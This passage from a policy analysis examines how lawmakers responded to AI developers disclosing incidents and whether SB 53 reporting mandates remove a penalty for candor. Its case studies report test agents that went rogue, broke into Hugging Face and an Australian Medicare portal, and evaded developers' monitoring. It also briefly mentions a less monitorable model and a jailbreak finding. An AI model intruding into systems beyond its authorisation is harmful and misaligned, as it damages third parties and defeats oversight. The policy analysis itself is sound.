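Anthropic replied on the day of the deadline and OpenAI a week late, but this had no visible effect on Casar's response. On 2 September he told each company that its response was "insufficient" and that it had failed to release its logs, and both letters contain the same paragraph about the company's "unwillingness" to provide information.

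Casar (2026) used OpenAI's fuller report to put pressure on Anthropic. He pointed out that OpenAI had published a full technical report on 26 August, and asked whether Anthropic would commit to one "of comparable depth", and by what date. He thanked Anthropic for its plan to work with METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, on an independent review, but wrote that nothing in Anthropic's answer suggested its own systems would ever have caught the intrusions. By then Anthropic looked less forthcoming than OpenAI, even though it had disclosed its incidents voluntarily.

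OpenAI gained little from setting this standard. In his letter to OpenAI, Casar (2026) treated its new reports as evidence that the incident was "far larger" than the company had first suggested. He wrote that about 1,200 agents had coordinated with one another and some 700 had joined the attack. Agents had first crossed OpenAI's internet boundary on 26 May, and its security systems had flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July, yet the tests continued. OpenAI would presumably have faced these complaints about its conduct however Casar had learned the facts, but he learned most of them from reports that OpenAI had published or helped to make possible.

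### Other responses in August

On 31 July, Andy Ogles and Delia Ramirez, the Republican chairman and senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee, asked OpenAI for a briefing. Their letter, published by the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026), is much milder than Casar's. They were concerned that OpenAI had apparently failed to detect the activity as it happened, but they looked forward to working with industry on better security for testing.

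State officials were harsher. On 3 August, 15 state attorneys general, led by Iowa's, wrote to OpenAI (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). All 15 were Republicans, according to *US states' scrutiny of OpenAI follows mounting concerns over Hugging Face hack* (Whitford, 2026). The attorneys general accused the company of having "unleashed" an experimental model without reasonable controls, said it may have broken consumer-protection and privacy laws, and told it to preserve its records. They also asked it to protect employees who report wrongdoing. On 24 August, Alabama's attorney general went further and announced a subpoena for OpenAI's documents (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026).

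The attorneys general used OpenAI's own words against it. They quoted its statement that the test ran without the filters that normally stop its models from pursuing dangerous cyber activity, and then a commentator's summary of this as "a lot of words for 'no guardrails'". They also demanded that the company stop all testing that fits OpenAI's own description of the test until it can show that it can test responsibly.

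That demand could discourage disclosure more than the criticism does. Developers run such tests to learn what a model can do before they release it, and much of what the public knows about dangerous capabilities comes from these tests. If a company has to give up a kind of test after reporting that one went wrong, it has a reason to report less or test less. The attorneys general also had a reasonable concern, because a test that breaks into another company is hard to defend as a safety measure. Requiring developers to secure the tests would have addressed that concern without an initial halt.

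Their letter does not mention Anthropic, which had published its incidents four days earlier. There are simpler explanations for this than a reward for frankness. The attack on Hugging Face was more serious, and 15 signatories may need more than four days to agree on a letter. State attorneys general were also already investigating OpenAI on a wide range of topics in June, before any of these disclosures, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026).

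Anthropic's post brought immediate calls for action in Congress. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote that day, "We can't run AI safety on the honor system", according to CFO Dive. She wanted hearings and a vote on the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill that would require developers to report critical safety incidents. On 10 August, Casar and 18 colleagues asked Speaker Mike Johnson for hearings at which the chief executives of the largest AI companies would answer questions under oath, according to his office's *Casar Leads Call For Congressional Hearings With AI CEOs* (2026). These requests addressed the whole industry, so they did less than the individual letters to single out a company for having reported.

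Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester, a Delaware Democrat, wrote to Meta two days after its statement. She wrote that she appreciated that Meta had "publicly shared its preliminary findings", and did not mention that the company had confirmed a press report (Office of Sen. Blunt Rochester, 2026). She asked 18 questions, with a deadline of 7 September, including requests for complete transcripts, a timeline with the time of discovery, and an explanation of any earlier incidents that Meta had not disclosed. Meta had said much less than Anthropic, but it still faced detailed questions because she asked for the missing information.

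### Hawley's inquiry and the proposed safety pact

By September, officials were complaining more about what OpenAI had left out. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation after OpenAI's August report. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack* dates his letter to 9 September. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he called it "reckless" that OpenAI had not taken more drastic action once its researchers knew the agents had gone rogue. He also objected that the company had "redacted many important details", and gave it until 1 October to answer 16 questions.

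Both complaints depended on OpenAI's report. Its findings prompted the investigation, and its gaps gave Hawley a further complaint. A spokesperson told CyberScoop that the company had investigated extensively and published a detailed report (*Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). This was true, but it didn't answer the complaint about redactions. Hawley also cited public warnings from Anthropic researchers that AI could kill everyone. That concern didn't come from OpenAI's disclosures, so the inquiry might have gone ahead at some point without them.

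On the same day, Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, wrote to OpenAI about incidents it had not disclosed. His letter (Office of Sen. Blumenthal, 2026) describes nearly 20,000 posts that OpenAI's agents had apparently left on an abandoned German website. The researchers who found the posts suggested that OpenAI had known by June and had cut off access. Blumenthal asked why OpenAI had told nobody, and whether it had restricted the independent review by METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. Citing the *New York Times*, he said the reviewers received data on a single week, while Casar said they could investigate the period from 26 June to 13 July.

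Blumenthal's treatment of OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, is closer to a penalty for candor. When OpenAI released the model in September, it disclosed that it was "less monitorable", meaning its reasoning was harder for people to check. Blumenthal took this as a sign that the company was putting performance and profit first, and asked why it had released the model at all. Objecting to such a decision is his job, but he would have had no similar disclosure to quote from a competitor that had never measured how monitorable its model was.

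Three state legislators responded to the Hugging Face incident by proposing a pact among the leading AI developers, and made no specific request of OpenAI. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, made the proposal on 4 September with Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois, who had written AI safety laws in their own states. The companies would negotiate the pact, called a Mutually Agreed Pacing framework, together, and independent third parties would verify it, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). The legislators called the agents' behavior "a warning shot to us all" and said that the pact would not replace laws, but that AI was probably advancing faster than governments could act.

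This approach avoids punishing one company for disclosing an incident, since every company that joined would bear the burden. But a voluntary pact does not bind companies that stay out. When the three made their proposal, Google had not yet acknowledged its May incident.

### The Australian inquiry

The Australian case is the clearest evidence that officials object to delay. In June, during training and evaluation, one of OpenAI's models was researching public spending on medicines for skin diseases in Victoria. It had trouble finding the information and entered a non-public part of a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, according to Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano*. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model reached anyone's medical records.

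OpenAI learned of the intrusion in August, while reviewing past training after the Hugging Face attack. It emailed a publicly listed government address on 10 September, twelve weeks after the intrusion. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese then made the matter public and said he was deeply disappointed by the delay. He also raised the matter at the United Nations General Assembly.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, flew to Sydney for a parliamentary hearing on 6 October and began with an apology. He said the company had wanted to understand the facts before contacting anyone, and had learned that it is "better to inform, even with partial information". According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he also said that staff had seen the matter as technical and looked for technical contacts. He conceded that they should have gone to ministers.

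Jo Briskey, the Labor member who chairs the committee, called the incident itself "utterly unacceptable", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Albanese complained about how long OpenAI took to tell his government. A prompt phone call in August would probably not have prevented Briskey's criticism, but it would have addressed much of Albanese's.

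Kwon also agreed that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not sent the email. The email led to an international embarrassment and a review of whether OpenAI had broken Australian law. Saying nothing might have avoided both, which could persuade a cynical company to keep quiet about a breach. But silence would have been a large risk, because the government might have found the intrusion itself and then investigated a cover-up as well.

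Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the same committee that his company had reviewed "hundreds of millions of transcripts" and found no similar breach of Australian government websites. Anthropic had an easier hearing on this subject because it had no such incident to explain, not because of its record of reporting.

Searching thoroughly for incidents is expensive. OpenAI said it was spending over $500,000 a day reviewing old data, and it had informed more than 100 organizations worldwide of incidents. Officials who compare companies by the number of incidents would give a better score to a company that spent less on searching.

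### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The federal government's most drastic action against a model that summer came before any of these disclosures. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone. The department lifted the last restrictions on 30 June.

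No official account supports the idea that Anthropic's warnings about its own models led to the administration's restrictions on the company. *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, 2026) quotes five Democratic senators, who wrote that the department cited an undisclosed security concern "later described as a narrow jailbreak finding". A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. The senators do not say who found it or whether Anthropic had reported it. A bipartisan group of House members had asked the administration on 18 June why it had acted, according to *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration’s Anthropic restrictions* (Duncan, 2026).

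The suspension makes it harder to claim that federal officials reserved their strongest response for the worst conduct. CyberScoop's *Dem senators criticize Trump administration decisionmaking on AI security risks* reports that the same senators thought the administration too passive about the Hugging Face attack and too heavy-handed about Fable 5. A developer would have learned little from the two cases together about how officials would respond to a disclosure.

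### Did prompt disclosure help?

Companies that disclosed incidents sooner appeared to fare somewhat better. OpenAI, which added to its account of the Hugging Face attack over several weeks, drew a subpoena, a Senate investigation and scrutiny from the attorneys general. Anthropic made its three incidents public within a week of finding them and faced mainly letters and calls for hearings. In Australia, OpenAI's delay itself drew complaints.

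But Anthropic did not do better than Google from 30 July to 18 September, the period when the comparison matters most. During those seven weeks, Anthropic answered questions from Congress about its incidents, while Google, which reportedly knew of its own, answered none. This is the best example in these cases of a candor penalty. The two companies' incidents were similar and involved the same testing firm, but Anthropic drew more scrutiny because it had published its incidents and Google hadn't.

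The size of this penalty is harder to judge. Anthropic had to answer awkward letters, which are a lighter penalty than fines, and Casar's questions were mostly about the intrusions and how the company had failed to notice them. He could have asked many of the same questions if one of the affected organizations had discovered the attack and gone to the press. Only the scrutiny that Anthropic could have avoided by keeping quiet counts as a penalty for reporting. Google's secret lasted about two months, so keeping quiet might only have delayed that scrutiny and added questions about the silence.

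A developer also loses less by disclosing an incident that others already know about. OpenAI had little chance of keeping the July attack quiet after Hugging Face had gone to law enforcement. The organizations that Anthropic reached, however, had noticed nothing, and Australia might not have noticed either. Companies have the strongest incentive to stay silent when no one else has noticed an incident, which is also when officials depend most on being told.

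Five incidents at four companies cannot settle whether officials treat developers better for disclosing promptly. The most serious attack was also among the most publicized, and OpenAI was already under investigation, so it is impossible to say how much of OpenAI's treatment came from slow or incomplete disclosure. The cases also influenced one another. Anthropic looked for incidents of its own because OpenAI had published, and Casar judged Anthropic's answers against OpenAI's report. Party politics may have played some part, since the attorneys general who wrote to OpenAI were all Republicans and Casar's fellow signatories were Democrats. Incidents that nobody has disclosed or discovered are missing, although they would be the best evidence of whether staying silent protects developers.

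Whether Anthropic's disclosure was prompt depends on when the count begins. It published the incidents six days after finding them, but more than three months after the first intrusion. It has also continued to choose how much to disclose. On 9 October it described further activity by its agents without naming the websites involved. Two people told the *New York Times*, in a passage that Willison quotes, that the agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department.

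Shortly before the Sydney hearing, OpenAI told the New South Wales government of another intrusion within 48 hours, far sooner than in the Medicare case. Because both cases involve the same company and country, comparing the state's response with the response to the Medicare case could reveal more about the value of prompt disclosure than comparing OpenAI with Anthropic, provided that the two intrusions prove similarly serious.

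## Would a reporting mandate remove the penalty for candor?

Supporters of mandatory reporting argue that it would remove the penalty for candor, because no developer would be put at a disadvantage by disclosing the same kinds of findings that every other developer has to disclose. Such a rule might have deprived Google of its seven quiet weeks in the summer of 2026, when Anthropic was answering Congress's questions about similar intrusions, but only if the rule covered such intrusions and Google expected the state to enforce it.

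### The argument for a level playing field

Anthropic made the argument most directly when it endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed the bill. Anthropic (2025) said the bill would formalize what the company and several rivals already did. It wrote that competition might push developers to "dial back" their safety work and what they disclose about it unless a law let them compete on "a level playing field where disclosure is mandatory, not optional".

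This was a prediction, and Anthropic named no company that had cut its disclosures. It wrote in the same post that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had adopted similar practices "while vigorously competing at the frontier", so voluntary disclosure had survived competition so far, at least in some form. There was evidence to the contrary that Anthropic did not cite, such as OpenAI's release of GPT-4.1 without a safety report earlier that year.

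Senator Scott Wiener's office had used the same phrase two months earlier in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, which said that SB 53 would create a level playing field by writing into law the voluntary commitments of Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to test models for safety and adopt safety protocols. His office repeated the claim in *What They Are Saying*, after the Legislature passed the bill. Holding every company to those commitments stops a competitor from saving money by dropping its safety plan. It helps less when a company is deciding whether to publish an embarrassing test result.

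The Legislature gave its reasons in the findings that open the act, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces. It found that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient" to protect the public. It concluded that the state needed "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". The findings mention competition once, as something that greater transparency can advance, but they do not mention a level playing field or any loss that candid developers suffer. The Legislature's main reason was that the government and the public need the information, which would be true even if candid developers suffered no loss.

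The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection came closest to describing the candor penalty. It observed that the level of detail in model cards varies widely between developers, which can create a "false impression that some foundation models are inherently safer or better than others". Readers who assume a model is safe because its card reports little put developers who disclose more at a disadvantage. The committee gave no example, but it could have used its own list of AI systems evading oversight, which named only GPT-4 and Claude 4.

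### An example with two developers

Suppose two developers have equally flawed models, and each must decide whether to publish the flaws it has found. The scores here are invented to illustrate the argument. If both publish, each gets 1, because customers trust the industry more and each company learns from the other's findings. If neither publishes, each gets 0. If only one publishes, it gets −3 because it receives bad press and loses customers, while its rival gets 2 by winning some of those customers.

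Each developer does better by staying silent, whatever the other does. If its rival publishes, silence brings 2 and publishing brings 1. If its rival is silent, silence brings 0 and publishing brings −3. Both therefore stay silent and get 0, although each would have got 1 if both had published. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can happen even when both companies are honest and careful about safety.

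If the state fines developers for silence, the payoff from silence falls by the expected fine, which is the amount multiplied by the chance that the state notices the silence and collects. If the rival publishes, silence now brings 2 minus the expected fine and publishing brings 1, so publishing is better once the expected fine exceeds 1. If the rival is silent, silence brings a loss equal to the expected fine and publishing still brings −3, so publishing is better only once the expected fine exceeds 3. An expected fine above 3 therefore makes publishing the best choice whatever the rival does. Both publish, and each gets 1. The level-playing-field argument works best in this case, since neither developer pays the fine and both are better off than they were without the law.

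An expected fine below 1 has no effect. A fine between 1 and 3 leaves two stable outcomes, because a developer will publish if it expects its rival to publish, and otherwise will stay silent and risk the fine. In that range, voluntary commitments could help even though they are unenforceable, because they give each developer some reason to expect the other to publish.

The happy result depends on there being only two choices. Suppose that a developer can also publish a thin report, which contains everything the law lists and nothing embarrassing. The state accepts it, so there is no fine, and readers react to it as they would to silence. With F for the expected fine, the developer's payoffs are these:

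| The developer's choice | If its rival publishes a full report | If its rival publishes a thin report or nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Full report | 1 | −3 |
| Thin report | 2 | 0 |
| Nothing | 2 − F | −F |

A developer does better with a thin report than a full one in both columns, so both developers publish thin reports and get 0, as they did before the law. No fine for silence can change this, even if the expected fine rises from 4 to 400, because a developer that publishes a thin report doesn't pay it. A developer that publishes a full report anyway still gets −3 if its rival's report is thin.

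The example is too pessimistic in at least one way, because it treats the choice as happening only once. Developers release models every few months and can respond to what their rivals did last time. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models, showing that competitors can cooperate on disclosure without a law. Readers may also learn to recognize a thin report and hold it against the company that wrote it. If they do, a developer gains less from a thin report, and a full one may become the better choice.

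### Conditions for a level field

Suppose an expected fine of 4 applies to only one of the two developers. That developer publishes, because −3 is better than −4, while its exempt rival stays silent and gets 2. Without the law both would have got 0, so the mandate has imposed the candor penalty on the only company it covers.

SB 53's fullest duties apply only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. That may not matter much while developers below the threshold are too small to take customers from those above it. But the business groups that wanted the bill amended thought small developers could be formidable, and they cited DeepSeek as their example.

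Reports also need comparable content, or companies will compete by publishing thin ones. The Legislature called for standardized reporting in its findings, but according to the committee's summary, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it asked for future rules that would make developers give more detail about their tests and safeguards, which suggests that it did not expect the bill alone to bring every rival's reports up to the level of its own.

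Whether a mandate removes the penalty also depends on who can read the reports. SB 53 makes safety frameworks and transparency reports public, but it exempts incident reports from California's public records law. If two developers report similar incidents to the state and only one also tells the public, that one can still look worse.

The fine for failing to report has to be large enough to influence a very large company. The Legislature cut SB 53's maximum from $10 million to $1 million per violation before passing it. *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025) reports that Anthropic's revenue had reached an annual rate of $7 billion by October 2025, which is $1 million about every 75 minutes. The embarrassment of a lawsuit by the attorney general may deter a developer more than the fine does, but nobody has measured either effect or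 knows what a developer gains by staying silent.

Finally, someone has to be able to check the reports. If a developer can leave out its worst results unnoticed, a report that falsely appears complete is even more attractive than a thin one. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required annual outside audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols. The audits would have started in 2030 to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow, according to the committee's analysis of that version. The Legislature then removed the audit requirement in response to opponents' concerns.

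The final law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. It also protects some whistleblowers, but late amendments removed contractors from that protection. As the committee points out, this leaves outside testers and auditors unprotected, who are among the people most likely to know what a developer has omitted.

The same round of changes raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. The Legislature made the bill easier for the industry to accept by covering fewer companies and reducing fines and checks. Opponents had ordinary reasons to want this, such as lower costs and less legal risk, but the changes weakened the case that the law would keep candid developers from being at a disadvantage to quiet ones.

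### Why a duty to disclose can discourage testing

Even if developers published full, truthful and comparable reports of every test, they could still run fewer tests. Economists have studied this problem in markets for ordinary goods, where a seller may know about a product's defects when the buyer does not.

In separate papers published in 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that sellers may disclose unflattering facts even when no law requires it, because buyers think worse of sellers who stay silent. For example, three sellers might have products that deserve scores of 90, 60 and 30, and each might be able to prove its score for free. If all three stay silent, buyers assume that each product is average and value it at 60, so the seller with the 90 reveals its score. The two remaining products average only 45, so the seller with the 60 reveals its score as well. Buyers can then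 infer that the last product deserves a 30. Economists call this process unraveling. If it worked for AI, the developer that published no blackmail result would look worst, and there would be no penalty for candor.

Unraveling works only if buyers know that the seller has the information, can trust what it reveals and draw the right conclusion from silence. These conditions often don't hold for AI developers' findings about misbehavior. An outsider usually cannot tell whether a company ran a blackmail test and hid the result or never ran one. Silence can also have an innocent explanation, such as OpenAI's claim that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. And a person who reads a headline about one company's model is unlikely to wonder what its competitors have not published.

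In *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (1985), Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite let sellers choose whether to test their products, and found that a duty to disclose can discourage testing. If testing is cheap and unobservable and disclosure is voluntary, buyers will doubt a seller that says it has no results, because it could have tested the product and hidden a bad result. The seller therefore tests and publishes. But if the law requires sellers to disclose any results they have, and buyers expect them to obey, a seller with no results can credibly say that it never tested. Buyers then treat its product as average, so a seller that fears a bad result may choose not to test.

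Steven Shavell's *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (1994) considers information that costs something to acquire. When disclosure is voluntary, a seller that investigates can use good news and withhold bad news. A duty to disclose means it can no longer withhold bad news, so it gains less from investigating and does less of it. Shavell did not regard this as necessarily bad, since sellers may otherwise spend too much on information that mainly helps them get a better price. That argument is weaker for AI because tests for misbehavior also benefit people who never buy the product, including the organizations whose systems a model might break into. A developer has little commercial reason to consider those benefits when deciding how much to test.

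Neither model describes AI companies exactly. Developers also test for misbehavior because they want to fix it, customers ask about it, and some of their staff consider it the most important part of the job. A duty to disclose does not remove these motives, but a mandate probably still needs to cover testing as well as reporting, so that a developer cannot avoid reporting a bad result by not looking for one.

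Prescribed tests also have drawbacks. Developers can train their models to do well on them, as the case of Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed. And a list of required tests cannot cover problems nobody has thought of yet. Anthropic came across Opus 4's false proof, for example, while reviewing training samples. A mandate could put developers on an equal footing for the required tests, but exploratory work would remain optional, and the developer that did the most of it would still have the most problems to report.

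### Crash reports from automated vehicles

Some supporters of SB 53 offered self-driving cars as a precedent. In Wiener's September release, Darius Emrani, a former autonomous vehicle engineer who runs a company for builders of AI agents, said transparency had made the self-driving industry safer. Federal crash reporting places the same duty on many manufacturers, but it also shows how the company that detects the most crashes can look the worst under an equal rule.

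The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued its Standing General Order on crash reporting in 2021. The order covers automated driving systems and "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human driver stays attentive. For Level 2, a manufacturer must report a crash if the system was in use within 30 seconds of the crash and the outcome was serious enough, such as a death or an air bag deployment.

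NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that a manufacturer's duty to report a crash begins when it receives notice of it. Some cars transmit data that alert the manufacturer almost immediately. Other manufacturers may rely on a customer's complaint, which may arrive late, fail to mention that the system was on, or never come. NHTSA warns that a manufacturer may report more crashes simply because it has better data.

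Tesla filed over 1,600 reports of crashes involving driver assistance, more than four out of every five, according to NPR (2025). NPR noted that Tesla collects far more crash data than other carmakers and has many more cars on the road using such systems. An unnamed source told Reuters that Tesla considered the crash-reporting rule unfair because the company's better data made it look responsible for too many of the crashes (*Trump team wants to scrap car-crash reporting rule that Tesla opposes*).

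Tesla could be right about this and still have a less safe system than its rivals. The reports can't show whether it does, because manufacturers do not have to tell NHTSA how many vehicles they have on the road or how far those vehicles travel. When NHTSA released the first data in 2022, it warned that the data "cannot be used to compare the safety of manufacturers against one another". Readers who see one company's name on most of the reports may well compare manufacturers anyway.

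Ford had the opposite problem. *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, which Consumer Reports submitted in 2026, discusses two fatal crashes that involved Ford's BlueCruise system. Ford was collecting data from its cars to evaluate the system, but it had not designed its data collection programs to transmit crash data. It learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from a social media post, and of the Philadelphia crash after a month, when the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) contacted the company. The NTSB listed "inadequate manufacturer awareness of crash events" among the safety issues it identified (NTSB (2026)).

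Consumer Reports complains that the order lets a manufacturer avoid reporting by not collecting the data, though it does not claim that Ford chose to be ignorant. It wants NHTSA to say that any manufacturer technically able to monitor its vehicles has a duty to identify and report incidents.

Incident reporting for AI has a similar weakness. Under SB 53, the 15-day deadline for reporting a critical safety incident runs from the day the developer discovers it. Anthropic discovered its three intrusions, and OpenAI discovered the one in Australia, only by searching old records. If a developer never searched its records, it would not discover such incidents, and the deadline would never start. Applied to AI, the Consumer Reports proposal would require developers to search the records they already have.

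Publishing rates as well as totals would also help. Anthropic's record of three incidents in some 141,000 runs may be better than a record of one incident in 500, but a reader who saw only the totals would think it was worse. Rates don't solve the problem of detection, since a company that misses most of its incidents will also report a low rate.

Tesla's experience suggests that a poorly designed mandate can lead the company that detects the most incidents to oppose mandatory reporting. Tesla wanted the order gone, and Reuters reported in December 2024 that Donald Trump's transition team had recommended scrapping it. NHTSA kept the order but narrowed it in 2025. Among other changes, the agency set a property damage minimum for reporting less severe crashes of automated vehicles and stopped requiring monthly reports from companies with no crashes, according to a 2026 notice in the Federal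 Register. Neither change let the public see which manufacturers were good at detecting crashes.

### Does mandatory reporting favor incumbents?

Two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture is when companies bend regulation to their own advantage. Sacks also said Anthropic was "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that was damaging startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

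Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. The investor Reid Hoffman defended Anthropic as "one of the good guys", though he said his firm had invested in it (Fortune, 2025).

Sacks's charge of capture is partly plausible. Anthropic was publishing long system cards before any law required them, so a duty to publish costs it little, while a rival that publishes nothing has to start from scratch. A company benefits when the law requires its competitors to do what it already does. But Anthropic said as much when it asked for a level playing field, and a mandate is supposed to remove the savings a rival makes by staying silent. To prove capture, Sacks would also need to show that the rule keeps competitors out or that the public gets too little for the cost.

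Amodei answered that SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption. He added that startups are among Anthropic's most important customers. He slightly overstated the exemption, because smaller companies that train frontier models must still tell the state about critical incidents and publish a short report with each model. The report covers basic facts such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses, which should be little burden for a company that can afford to train such a model.

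In August 2026, Sacks warned that a regulatory agency for AI would leave models waiting in long queues for approval and handicap the United States against China (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*). This is a serious objection to licensing, but it has little force against SB 53, which lets a developer release a model without approval as long as it publishes the required report.

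Kahn, the AI editor at *Fortune*, replied that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules, though he conceded that large chains probably find such rules easier to follow. His example shows that regulation and competition can coexist, but not whether this rule favors Anthropic.

The business groups that opposed SB 53 had different objections. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, said the bill's "sweeping restrictions" would discourage entrepreneurship, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies thought the bill was too easy on small developers and wanted it to focus on a model's risk rather than its developer's size. They quoted the governor's working group, which had cautioned against thresholds based on the developer.

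These complaints conflict, which makes a mandate difficult to design. Exempting small companies answers most of Sacks's charge, but it leaves the candid developer with rivals that can stay silent. Covering every developer of a powerful model would put them on more equal terms, at a higher cost to newcomers. If the purpose is to remove the penalty for candor, the California Chamber had the better argument. An exemption based on revenue does little harm while the exempt companies are far behind, but it should end once one of them can compete with the leaders.

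IAPP also notes that OpenAI and Meta did not publicly oppose SB 53. This may be a sign that the bill did not seriously threaten Anthropic's largest rivals, but they may also have left public opposition to trade groups.

### Does candor already pay?

Another objection is that developers do not need protection because customers and officials reward openness. Anthropic gave this view some support when it endorsed SB 53, writing that sharing its safety research and explaining its decisions "strengthens rather than weakens our work". If that is true of its business as well as its research, it is unclear why competition would push a company to disclose less.

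Amodei said in October 2025 that Anthropic's annualized revenue had grown from $1 billion to $7 billion in nine months, a period that included the blackmail headlines. By August 2026 it had reached $65 billion, according to a Bloomberg report that Kahn cites. Given this growth, it is unlikely that the company lost many customers by being candid. Whether candor helped is unclear, because Anthropic was also selling popular coding tools, and nobody knows how fast it would have grown if it had said less about its models' faults.

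Now suppose that in the invented example a developer that publishes alone makes a small gain, 0.5 instead of −3, and the other numbers stay the same. Publishing is now the better choice when the rival is silent, because 0.5 is more than 0. But when the rival publishes, silence is still better, because it brings 2 and publishing brings only 1. The stable outcome is for one developer to publish and the other to stay silent and benefit from it. This looks more like the AI industry than the original example does, since some companies published long accounts of their models' faults for years while others published late or not at all.

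A reward for trust weakens the claim that candid developers will soon give up, but there is still a case for a mandate because the silent company in this version has no reason to publish voluntarily. An expected fine above 1 would be enough to make it publish, as long as it could not satisfy the law with a report that disclosed little.

Whether candor benefits a developer also depends on the audience. A large customer that reads system cards before buying may well trust the company with the more thorough one. A legislator looking for an alarming example, or someone who reads only the headline, has less reason to credit the company for being thorough, so the same disclosure could help a developer with its customers but hurt it in Congress.

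### Relative losses and public alarm

A mandate can at best stop a developer from looking worse than equally flawed competitors. It cannot make the findings less alarming, and it may produce more of them. The investor Gavin Baker complained in August 2026 that Amodei's warnings were turning the public against AI and increasing opposition to data centers. Amodei answered that the cause was "fundamentally a crisis of trust", and that companies would have to deliver the benefits they had promised. Whichever of them is right, a law that levels the field between developers would not resolve public opposition to the industry as a whole.

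The invented example assumed that both developers gain when both publish. If public alarm outweighs the gain in trust, each might get −1 instead of 1. An expected fine above 3 would still make both publish, but it would leave them worse off than if both had stayed silent. The mandate could still be good policy, because the payoffs count only the two companies, and the public may be much safer for knowing what they found. But both developers would have a reason to oppose it, and the promise of a level playing field would not persuade them.

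Some official reactions also do not depend on how companies compare. The 15 attorneys general responded to OpenAI's report by demanding a halt to the tests. If officials responded to every report that way, a mandate would spread the burden evenly across developers but give each of them less reason to test.

Required disclosures can also create legal risks. Lily Li, a lawyer and the founder of Metaverse Law, told IAPP that consumers might use SB 53 disclosures as evidence in lawsuits over unfair or deceptive practices. Such lawsuits could be useful if they exposed false claims about safety. But a frank account of a model's faults gives plaintiffs more evidence than a vague one, so a developer worried about being sued has a reason to say little in its report even when all its rivals must report too.

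## What must a developer report about misbehavior under California's SB 53?

SB 53 does not impose a general duty on developers to report model misbehavior. Most of its duties concern catastrophic risk. They cover a model that lies to its developer or breaks into another company's computers mainly when its conduct relates to a risk of mass casualties or enormous damage, or when someone gets hurt.

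The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the act as the first state law aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of frontier AI. The enacted text, which AGORA reproduces, sets up four channels for information, two of them public and two leading to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), the state's disaster agency.

| Channel | Who must use it | What it contains | Who can read it |
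|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Large frontier developers | How the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risk | The public |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers | Basic facts about a new model; large developers add summaries of risk assessments | The public |
| Critical safety incident report | All frontier developers | The date, a short description and why the event qualifies | Cal OES, which may pass it to other officials |
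| Internal-use summary | Large frontier developers | Any assessment of catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models | Cal OES staff who need to know |

### Which models and risks the law covers

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later rounds of training. Any company that has trained such a model, or begun to, is a frontier developer. If the company and its affiliates together have more than $500 million in revenue, it is a large frontier developer.

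Outsiders may not be able to tell which models count, since the act does not require developers to publish how much computing power they used. Even legislators seem unsure. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at a hearing on 10 August 2026 that no company had met the bill's thresholds when it passed, and that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with it (transcript in CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026). Mission Local took her to mean the thresholds for reporting an incident, but she may have meant those for computing power.

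A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of these things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
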